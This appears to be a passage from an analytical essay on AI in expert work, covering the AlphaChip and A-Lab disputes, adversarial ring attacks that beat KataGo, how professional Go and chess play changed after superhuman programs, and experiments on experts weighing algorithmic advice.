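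Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two evaluations he reviewed. But nearly everyone has a stake in this dispute. Goldie and her co-authors were defending their own work, and Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, an older tool that Google claimed to have beaten. *Nature* investigated Google's paper, and in September 2024 it published an addendum and removed its warning note. Goldie and colleagues say the journal found little that needed correcting.

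Kahng's group then repeated its tests to address most of these complaints. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised to cover events up to November 2025) describes the new tests. The group used the pre-trained version that Google had released, raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the recommended training and added designs for newer chips. On the one modern test case that Google has made public, the group's runs scored better than Google's own reference run, so the group was probably using the program properly.

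Annealing had the best proxy cost on six of nine test cases, and AlphaChip on the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five cases out of six. One of those designs, a processor called BlackParrot, gave these results, where lower is better in every column:

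| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (human = 100) | Total signal lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained AlphaChip | 0.970 | 128 | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 112 | 3,013 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 89 | 356 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 100 | 322 |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while annealing had the best proxy cost but by far the worst timing. This weakens the case for AlphaChip, because a program can minimise the proxy cost without producing the chip an engineer wants. For the same reason, it weakens one of the critics' favourite results, annealing's wins on proxy cost. Goldie and colleagues reject an earlier study in which Kahng's group examined how well the proxy predicts final quality.

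The difference in computing time is easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues estimate that AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on BlackParrot, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial tool. These estimates count one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

#### What production use adds

Google's best evidence is that its engineers keep using the layouts. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip produced 10, 15 and 25 layouts for three successive generations of Google's AI chips. They recall that they had to "work for a long time to build enough trust" with the chip team, even after the program was beating human experts on the measured criteria. The team's engineers were cautious specialists, and a bad layout would have been expensive. Markov suggests that Google may have accepted inferior layouts to support its research, but that seems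 an odd risk with a product worth billions.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in production, so they were good enough to manufacture, and perhaps better than what its engineers would have drawn. Outsiders can't tell whether another program would have done better. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial tools in a blind internal study in 2020, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1 with a few ties, but that software licences forbid them to publish the comparison.

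According to Cheng and colleagues, Google still hadn't fully released the data or the code as of November 2025. Patrick Madden, another chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the dispute by running the public benchmarks itself. The critics now have the stronger case on those benchmarks, and they have published enough for others to check it. It remains open whether AlphaChip is the best choice for Google's own chips, because only Google can test that. Other uses of AI in chip design don't depend on the outcome of the dispute over this method. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in a chip of its own.

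### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, a laboratory in which robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that computers have predicted. Software chooses the recipes, identifies what each attempt produced and tries again if the attempt failed. According to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), the A-Lab was originally reported to have made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. The team presented the compounds as new.

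Crystallographers and solid-state chemists soon doubted both that the A-Lab had identified its products correctly and that the products were new. The A-Lab had identified them by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scattered by a crystal form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match doesn't prove that the structure is right, because another structure may match just as well.

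*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the critique of the A-Lab by Leeman and colleagues, who argued that automated refinement wasn't reliable enough and that the predictions had neglected disorder. The prediction software gives every element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real material two similar metals may share the same positions at random. The disordered version is often a compound that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

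X-rays aren't good at settling this question. Ordering two metals adds extra peaks to the pattern, but in the simplest ordered structure their strength relative to the main peaks is roughly

((*Z*₁ − *Z*₂) / (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂))²,

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the numbers of electrons in the two kinds of atom. For chromium and iron, with 24 and 26 electrons, the extra peaks are about 600 times weaker than the main ones, so they can easily disappear in the noise. Software that starts from the ordered structure may then report a good fit to a disordered material.

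Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team responded in *Nature* in 2026 with an *Author Correction*. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 of these and judged the other four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They also explained that they had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

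The critics were therefore right about the novelty claim, which most readers had understood in the ordinary sense. The correction supports most of the A-Lab's identifications, though the re-analysis came from the team that had made the original claim. Other measurements could help identify the doubtful compounds. Neutrons, for instance, scatter from atomic nuclei and can often distinguish metals that look almost identical in X-ray measurements. The A-Lab's demonstration that robots can make predicted compounds with little human help still holds up fairly well.

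Researchers have raised similar objections to other materials programs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that Cheetham and Seshadri examined the huge set of crystals that Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted and found little evidence of candidates that were at once new, credible and useful. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper by Juelsholt whose title states that Microsoft's MatterGen program "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

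### Superhuman Go programs that lose

After Move 37, Go players had good reason to doubt their first reaction to a strange computer move. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes positions that amateurs judge correctly and the far stronger program KataGo badly misjudges.

Researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching for a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't inspect the network's inner workings. The adversary plays weak, odd-looking Go. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time and loses the whole ring.

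The original adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo, and the attack could still succeed when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. People can also easily learn to defend against the attack.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved versions and tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The table gives the results of new attacks on the defended programs. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move.

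| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

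The defences worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on. The nine-round version lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries, but a new adversary beat it after training with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. The new rings looked much like the old ones to people, who could defend against them about as easily.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and ring attacks beat that version too. They suspect self-play is the cause. A program trained that way seldom meets an opponent trying to build these rings, so it has little chance to learn what they mean.

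A winning record is strong evidence of how a program will do in the kinds of game it has played, but weak evidence for other kinds. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row, we can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 0.3% of such games. That figure assumes that future opponents will play like past ones, so it doesn't apply to an opponent who knows about the ring and can bring it about in nearly every game. A Go player who says that KataGo's ring is in trouble may therefore well be right, even if they would lose a thousand ordinary games to KataGo.

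### Five ways to fail, and how people found out

| Failure | Example | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Chip layouts with a low proxy cost and late signals | Completing the layouts and measuring the timing |
| Missing constraint | The tokamak controller's use of the wrong coils | Engineers looking at how the controller used the machine |
| Faulty simulator or data | Feldt's aircraft brakes, whose forces rolled over to zero; the A-Lab's uncertain identifications | Inspecting the simulator; re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand |
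| Weak comparison | AlphaChip against poorly tuned annealing | Running a stronger version of annealing on public test cases |
| Overclaimed novelty | The A-Lab's "new" compounds | Comparing the compounds with known materials and the training data |

KataGo's blind spot is probably another case of faulty data, since its training games had too few rings of stones. Ordinary opponents hadn't exposed the weakness in years of play before an opponent trained to look for weaknesses found it.

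A wrong objective and a missing constraint can look alike, but they need different fixes. Banning a few coils was enough for the tokamak, because the reward for a stable plasma was otherwise sensible. A similar ban would not fix the chip layouts, because a layout with worse timing can score better. Designers would need to change the score or judge the finished layouts by some other measure.

Critics said that Google had tested a weak version of annealing, but Google's researchers also said that Kahng's group had tested a weak version of AlphaChip. Kahng's group responded by rerunning its tests with stronger versions of both. Google has published no comparable rerun on the public test cases.

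## Game records: how machine strategies spread among professionals

Zhou Ruiyang said that AlphaGo made players feel free to try any move. Researchers can check whether play changed, because organisers and enthusiasts have kept move-by-move records of professional Go for centuries. To measure whether it improved, they can use a program much stronger than any professional as an outside standard. They can't rely on wins and losses, because if all professionals improve together, their results against each other look the same as before.

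### Grading millions of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player actually made. If *B* and *H* are those two percentages, the quality of the human move is

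100 − (*B* − *H*).

A professional whose move leaves a 49% chance of winning, where KataGo's choice would have left 52%, scores 97.

The weakness of this standard is that it relies on KataGo's own evaluations, so a player could score higher just by copying the program's preferences. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, tested a similar measure, based on another program, Leela Zero, against evidence that didn't depend on any program. Winners' moves fell short of the program's choice by 3.43 percentage points on average, and losers' moves by 3.88. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional confessed to using a program during an online match. Her average shortfall in that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. The difference between winners and losers is small compared with the variation from move to move, so the measure is of little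 use for judging a single game, but it is good enough for averages over millions of moves.

### Seven decades of professional Go

Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professionals' moves barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. They had expected steady progress before AlphaGo. Their estimate compares each player's moves across the years, so it would largely miss progress that came from each generation starting out stronger than the last. This also makes the later rise more striking, because it means established players got better.

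The researchers also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in earlier games in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. This score tends to fall over time as more sequences become known. It jumped after superhuman programs arrived, which fits Zhou's description.

To connect the two measures, Shin and colleagues ran a regression that estimated the quality of a move from whether it was its game's novel move, whether it came before or after superhuman AI, and the combination of the two. It allowed for differences between players and between move numbers. These are the results, in percentage points of winning chance, with other moves before AI set to zero:

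| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before AI, novel moves, those that left known paths, were on average about 0.608 points worse than other moves. Afterwards both kinds were better, but novel moves had improved by 0.515 points more, which cut the difference to about 0.093. In this model, novel moves had therefore become better than the other moves played before AI, and almost as good as the other moves played after it. The paper's abstract describes novel moves as having become "associated with higher decision quality", which a reader could easily take to mean that they had overtaken other moves.

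Some of the "other" moves are also unfamiliar, because this definition allows only one novel move per game and every move after it continues an unprecedented sequence. The regression therefore compares the first departure from earlier games with the rest of the opening, which is narrower than comparing originality with tradition.

#### Memorised moves

Players might have produced these results by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

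The last test does not rule out memorisation. A whole-board position can be new even when one corner follows a sequence the player has memorised, and professionals memorise many corner sequences. The test with the matching moves removed does not rule it out either, because a player may have memorised a different program's choice or KataGo's second choice.

To test whether players' new moves were copied from AI, the researchers generated 600,000 AI moves and added them to the records as if they had been played just before the change, so that any human move repeating one of these sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. Together, the tests make it unlikely that players only recited what they had seen, though memorised sequences may still account for a fair part of the improvement.

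### When players got programs of their own

Professionals could see AlphaGo's moves in its matches, but they couldn't run the program themselves. From 2017 they could install other strong programs at home, enter their own games and see the estimated winning chance of any move, along with the replies the program expected.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied this change in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, using thirty moves from each of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019. Before the first such program came out in February 2017, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%, and players chose the program's top suggestion more often. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so the improvement reflects what they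 had learned beforehand.

Much of the gain came from avoiding bad mistakes. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of this work, estimates that the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points. So some of the improvement after AI came from fewer lapses in ordinary play rather than from strange moves that experts used to reject.

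#### Conscripts as a comparison group

A comparison of play before and after a date can't show what else changed around that date. Shin and colleagues quote Lee Sedol as saying that AlphaGo made him realise he had to study Go more. If other professionals felt the same and studied more, their moves would have improved even without ideas from machines.

Shin, Kim and Kim found a partial answer in South Korean military service. Young men must serve for 18 to 24 months, during which professionals can play in a tournament at most about once a month and have little chance to study with a powerful computer. The researchers compared players who were serving when the programs appeared with those who weren't. After open-source programs arrived in October 2017, players with access narrowed their gap to the program by 0.278 percentage points more than the conscripts did. Military service alone doesn't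 seem to explain this, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no similar disadvantage.

Between AlphaGo's match in March 2016 and October 2017, the estimated advantage of professionals outside the army was only 0.076 points. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned little from seeing AlphaGo's moves and began to improve when they could see its reasoning. The evidence that they learned little from the moves is thin. With a standard error of 0.133, the earlier effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of about 0.18 points to a gain of about 0.34, a range that includes the later effect.

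The software shows percentages and likely continuations but doesn't explain why one move is better. Perhaps a bigger advantage than seeing this output was that players could test their own ideas. A player who thought a recommended move was wrong could enter the refutation and see the software's reply.

The comparison with conscripts can't show how much AI improved the profession as a whole. A player on leave can copy an opening from last month's tournament without using a program, so AI probably influenced the comparison group too. This would make the measured difference smaller than AI's total effect. AI is still the most likely main cause of the improvement, because the change came suddenly after decades with little improvement and players' moves increasingly matched the programs' choices.

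### The early 3-3 invasion

One of the new moves is simple enough to follow from rejection to common use. Many Go games start with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The stone faces the centre but leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally between the stone and the corner, and usually secure a small territory.

Before 2017, teachers warned students against invading the corner early. The invader gets the corner, but the defender gets a wall of stones facing outwards, which is most valuable when the board around it is still empty. Professionals normally waited until other stones had reduced the wall's value.

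A later version of AlphaGo, which played dozens of fast online games against professionals around New Year 2017, invaded corners while the board was still nearly empty. In the textbook sequence, the invader made a further exchange along the second line, which settled the corner but also repaired weaknesses in the defender's wall. AlphaGo left that exchange out, so the wall remained open to attack. The professionals had judged the invasion together with the exchange, which made it worse, so their objection was partly right about the sequence they knew.

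Professionals were soon playing early 3-3 invasions in tournaments, and the move is now routine. They could study 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, which DeepMind released in May 2017. A player could adopt the move after seeing it win, but the open-source programs that followed also let anyone test how a defender might resist it.

### A new set of corner sequences

The invasion is part of a much larger change in how professionals play the corners. A standard corner sequence in Go, called a joseki, is supposed to leave both sides about equally well off, and players refined many of these sequences over generations. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play began, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

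The sequences that had dominated before 2017 quickly went out of use. The most popular sequence of the AI period had almost never appeared before, and soon made up 18.7% of the total. By the programs' estimates, the new sequences are better balanced, and the old ones had often favoured one side without players realising it.

Professionals also began to choose from a smaller set. The four commonest sequences had accounted for 8 to 13% of play for about fifteen years, and their share rose to 37%. Another way to see the change is to add up the squares of all the sequences' shares. If *p* stands for each share, then

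1 / Σ*p*²

is the number of equally popular sequences that would produce the same concentration. The sum of squares rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so the variety of corner play fell from the equivalent of 200 sequences to the equivalent of 20.

This can coexist with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because games can depart from known sequences early even as their parts become more alike. A board has four corners, and if players have 20 equally common ways to play each, they can still combine them in 20⁴, or 160,000, ways, before counting differences in order and direction.

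### Four centuries of openings

The AI years look less exceptional when compared with a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly through their first two moves. Allowing for the symmetry of the board, there are 16,902 possible pairs of opening moves. Players had used only 256 of them, and eight pairs covered 90% of the games.

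Beheim found that the major upheaval in openings came in the early twentieth century, when players in Japan dropped openings that had been common for hundreds of years and tried many new ones, most of which later disappeared. Variety was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's match, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. Beheim calls the disruption from the programs modest and short-lived.

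"Short-lived" here refers to the speed of change from one year to the next. If everyone switches to a new opening in 2018 and keeps playing it, the speed drops again in 2019, even though nobody has gone back to the old one. No new families of openings formed, even when Beheim compared games up to their fiftieth move, and this is better evidence that the shift was small.

His results are compatible with the turnover in corner play, because professionals changed what they do in a corner much more than where they begin. The first two moves usually go into empty corners, and an early 3-3 invasion can't happen until the opponent has a stone in the corner, so a count of first moves will miss it.

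The stability of the openings suggests that professionals' judgement about where to start was mostly sound. Later versions of AlphaGo learned without any human games and still arrived at opening families that professionals already used. People remember AlphaGo's departures from expert play, such as Move 37, more than this agreement.

### Chess and the rook's pawn

Chess provides an older and in some ways cleaner test, because players in Western Europe had access to chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989, so researchers can compare the two groups during the years between. Gaessler and Piezunka did this in a 2023 study, which Choi and colleagues discuss in their work on move quality, and found that practising against a machine helped weaker players who had few opportunities to train. Those computers were weaker than the best players, though, so they served more as practice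 partners than as a source of ideas the masters had missed.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess through self-play. In 2017 DeepMind published games in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It often advanced the rook's pawn, at the edge of the board, far up the side where the enemy king sheltered. Beginners learn not to spend time on edge pawns, and a pawn so far from home can be hard to defend later. In AlphaZero's games, the pawn took squares away from the king, which often remained short of room until the end.

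Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his play. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan devoted a chapter of *Game Changer* (2019), their book about the program, to advancing the rook's pawn. Strong players had attacked with that pawn long before AlphaZero, and the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for it. AlphaZero seems to have made players more willing to advance it, even before they have a specific target. Testimony and selected games support this, but they can't show how large the change was. A count of these advances would also have to separate AlphaZero's influence from that of the other programs grandmasters study with, many of which came to recommend the same move.

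Beheim, reviewing other researchers' work, reports that chess openings have changed only gradually in the AI period, and that AlphaZero's arrival had no clear effect on players' overall skill. AlphaZero also came to choose many of the same first moves as people, in roughly similar proportions. As in Go, it differed from experts mostly in its later moves, where differences are harder to count. Researchers have since taught some of its ideas directly to grandmasters.

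### Whether everyone now plays alike

Professional Go players practise daily with programs such as KataGo and reproduce its moves instead of developing their own style, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. That article summarises *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Michelle Kim's report from Seoul for MIT Technology Review (February 2026). *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) cites a 2022 study of the Korean league, in which Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, chose the program's move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%.

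Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the records that Shin and colleagues graded, about 40% of moves matched KataGo's choice, even though most of the years covered came before anyone could have copied it. That figure and Shin Jinseo's come from different stages of the game and possibly different programs, so they aren't directly comparable. But strong players often choose the same move as a strong program because the move is good, so Shin Jinseo's higher rate might reflect his strength as much as imitation.

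The corner sequences are better evidence that play has become more uniform, since researchers measured them the same way before and after. But AI may not be the only cause. Beheim found that variety in openings was greatest when players formed many small communities, and that it declined as they merged into a few large ones. Online play had been connecting professionals for two decades before AlphaGo, so a good idea could already spread everywhere and displace the alternatives.

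Learning would also lead players to converge somewhat, since they should stop using a corner sequence that gives one side an advantage. It would be more worrying if they abandoned moves that are just as good as the ones they keep. A program always ranks one move first, even when the difference from the next is too small to matter to a human player, and a player short of study time may learn only the first. Players' choices would then narrow more than the program's estimates justify.

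Players also disagree about who benefits. 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026) reports Lee Sedol's view that AI has widened the gap between professionals because the best ones use it better. Choi and colleagues' study of move quality found that players at every level improved, but that less skilled players and younger players gained more. Both could be true, since the study covered play only up to 2019, and a weaker player may quickly improve their opening with a program's help but still lose later in the game.

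### Copying and understanding

Professionals also copied each other long before they had programs to copy. Beheim describes an opening move that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Presumably some had worked out what was wrong with the move while others trusted his judgement, but the game records look the same in either case.

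Adoption of a machine's move is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the player understands the move. In 2021, the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players adopted them more because they could work out the reasons for the moves, which the software doesn't give. That is plausible, but top players may also have more time to prepare, or more to lose from an inferior opening. The study also found that professionals now take less time over these sequences and save it for later in the game, which they could do whether they understood the sequences thoroughly or had memorized them.

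Moves in unfamiliar positions are more revealing, and the evidence from them is mixed. The better replies to unexpected moves suggest that players had learned something general. But when Shin, Kim and Kim, whose records end in March 2020, looked beyond the opening, they found no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140, where professionals fell furthest behind the program. Either the lessons of the opening didn't carry over to complicated fighting, or players needed more than two and a half years to apply them there.

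Shin Jinseo's win over KataGo with a two-stone head start is a small indication of what a professional can do now. He lost the first game but came back to win the match, taking the last game by eleven and a half points, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. This was a good result given that, as Lantz notes, the strong program FineArt beats professionals about 90% of the time in casual games at a minute per move, even after giving them two stones. But the match had only three games, and no professional from before AlphaGo ever played KataGo on the same terms. In 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, Shin says that he didn't beat AI but is sure he has narrowed the gap.

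## Experiments and workplace studies of experts given machine advice

Professional Go players had years to test programs' moves at home, but most specialists who get advice from a machine have much less time. A radiologist may have three minutes to decide whether a mark on an image means anything. Experiments can help show why people accept or dismiss a single recommendation.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

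In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons in which statistical formulas forecast better than people did. Later studies mostly had the same result, but people often still preferred the human forecast. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that this is partly because people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

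In their first study, 361 people with an average age in the low twenties played admissions officers. They used application details to predict how real business students had ranked in their class, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

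The model was the better choice in every group. But people who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance "algorithm aversion". On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People made larger mistakes than the model, but seeing those mistakes didn't significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Algorithm aversion was weaker in another task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

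Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Half read that the figure was other participants' average estimate, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

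weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and then guesses 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for the same advice from people.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. The participants in Logg's experiments hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model's forecasts were also fairly willing to choose it. People's preference also depends on whose estimate the alternative is. When Logg and colleagues offered a choice, 88% of people preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. So some apparent distrust of machines is probably confidence in one's own judgment. This may be why people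 will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

#### What the experts did differently

Nearly all these participants were lay people. For their last experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals and compared them with 301 lay people. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and forecast three events. The lay people again gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, so they weren't averse to algorithms in particular.

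The researchers conclude that ignoring the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate than the lay people. That conclusion rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on them wasn't very good. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score adds the squared errors in the probabilities of the two outcomes, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a fully confident wrong one. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla's car deliveries, 0.42 on whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017, and 1.55 on sanctions over a cyber attack, which were imposed two days before the deadline. The average is about 0.68, worse than the 0.50 that answering "50%" every time would have scored. The professionals might still have been more accurate if they had used the advice, but a fairer test of whether ignoring advice hurts them would need many more events.

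### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Chess experiments suggest that specialists may also miss what a machine finds because the first idea that comes to mind stops them from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One, which took five moves, was the smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was quicker but less familiar. According to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, once players had recognised the smothered mate, they seemed unable to notice the quicker one. When the researchers moved a bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players found the quicker mate, which showed that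 they had the necessary skill.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report from chess players' eye movements that the first idea kept directing their attention to information that fitted it, even though the players believed they were looking for alternatives. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that the familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, although the very best players were less prone to the effect.

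These experiments explain why experts fail to find a solution, not why they reject one that somebody shows them. A chess player who is shown the quicker mate can check it in seconds. The effect could matter more where checking is slow, because a specialist who already has an answer may look mainly at evidence that supports it. Many hospitals have doctors form their own opinion before they see a program's. That keeps the two opinions independent, but doctors might then judge the program's answer with their own firmly in mind.

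### Chemists who didn't know which route was the machine's

Chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, breaking it into simpler molecules until they reach ones they can buy. For decades, they complained that planning programs proposed steps any chemist could see were unreasonable. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017) describes a program that learned from 12.4 million published reactions. One neural network suggests steps, another filters out those that probably won't work, and a search similar to AlphaGo's combines the rest into complete routes.

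The researchers asked 45 graduate-level chemists in China and Germany to choose between two routes to the same molecule, based on plausibility and personal preference. One route came from the scientific literature and the other from the program, and both had the same number of steps. Neither the chemists nor the people running the test knew which was which. Across nine molecules, the chemists chose the program's routes 57.0% of the time and the published ones 43.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

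A second test compared the program with an older search method that used the same reaction rules but had no neural networks to weed out bad steps. The chemists preferred the newer program's routes 68.2% of the time, a statistically significant difference. This makes it unlikely that they were choosing carelessly in the first test.

Segler and colleagues conclude that chemists can no longer distinguish the program's routes from real ones. That goes a little further than the test supports, because chemists were asked which route they preferred, not which one a machine had made. With only nine molecules, the test could also have missed a real preference. More importantly, chemists had carried out the published routes in a laboratory, while the program's routes were untested. The result shows that the old complaint about obviously unreasonable steps no longer applied to molecules like these,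 but not that the routes would work as well as the published ones. The researchers also say their method couldn't yet handle complex natural products or reliably predict the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms.

The test can't show how the chemists would have reacted if they had known the source. A third group judging the same pairs with the sources labeled would have made it possible to separate objections to the chemistry from objections to the machine.

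### Radiologists and a program better than most of them

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), radiologists knew they were getting advice from a program, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate. The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average.

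The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. With each chest X-ray, a radiologist received the program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The radiologists had all already read about the program's record and studied 50 examples of its output.

When the radiologists saw the program's predictions, the average gap between its probabilities and theirs shrank by 18.3%. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the program gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, and reduced the accuracy of those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Clinical history, which the program didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

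#### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two opinions. Let *O* be a radiologist's own odds that a condition is present. Let *L* be how many times likelier the program's output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. In a slightly simplified version of the model, the radiologist's new odds are

*O* × *L*^*b*.

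A radiologist who gives the program the right weight has *b* = 1. The researchers found that *b* was below 1 on average, so the radiologists gave the program too little weight. On its own, that mistake can't do harm, because the radiologist's opinion still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

The harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the program's output as independent of their own judgment, even though both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1, or 67%. The program's output is based on the same shadow and, taken alone, would triple the odds. Treating it as fresh evidence gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. If the output reflects nothing except that shadow, the right answer is still 67%. A radiologist with *b* = 0.5 would end up at about 78%, because giving the program too little weight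 partly compensates for counting the shadow twice.

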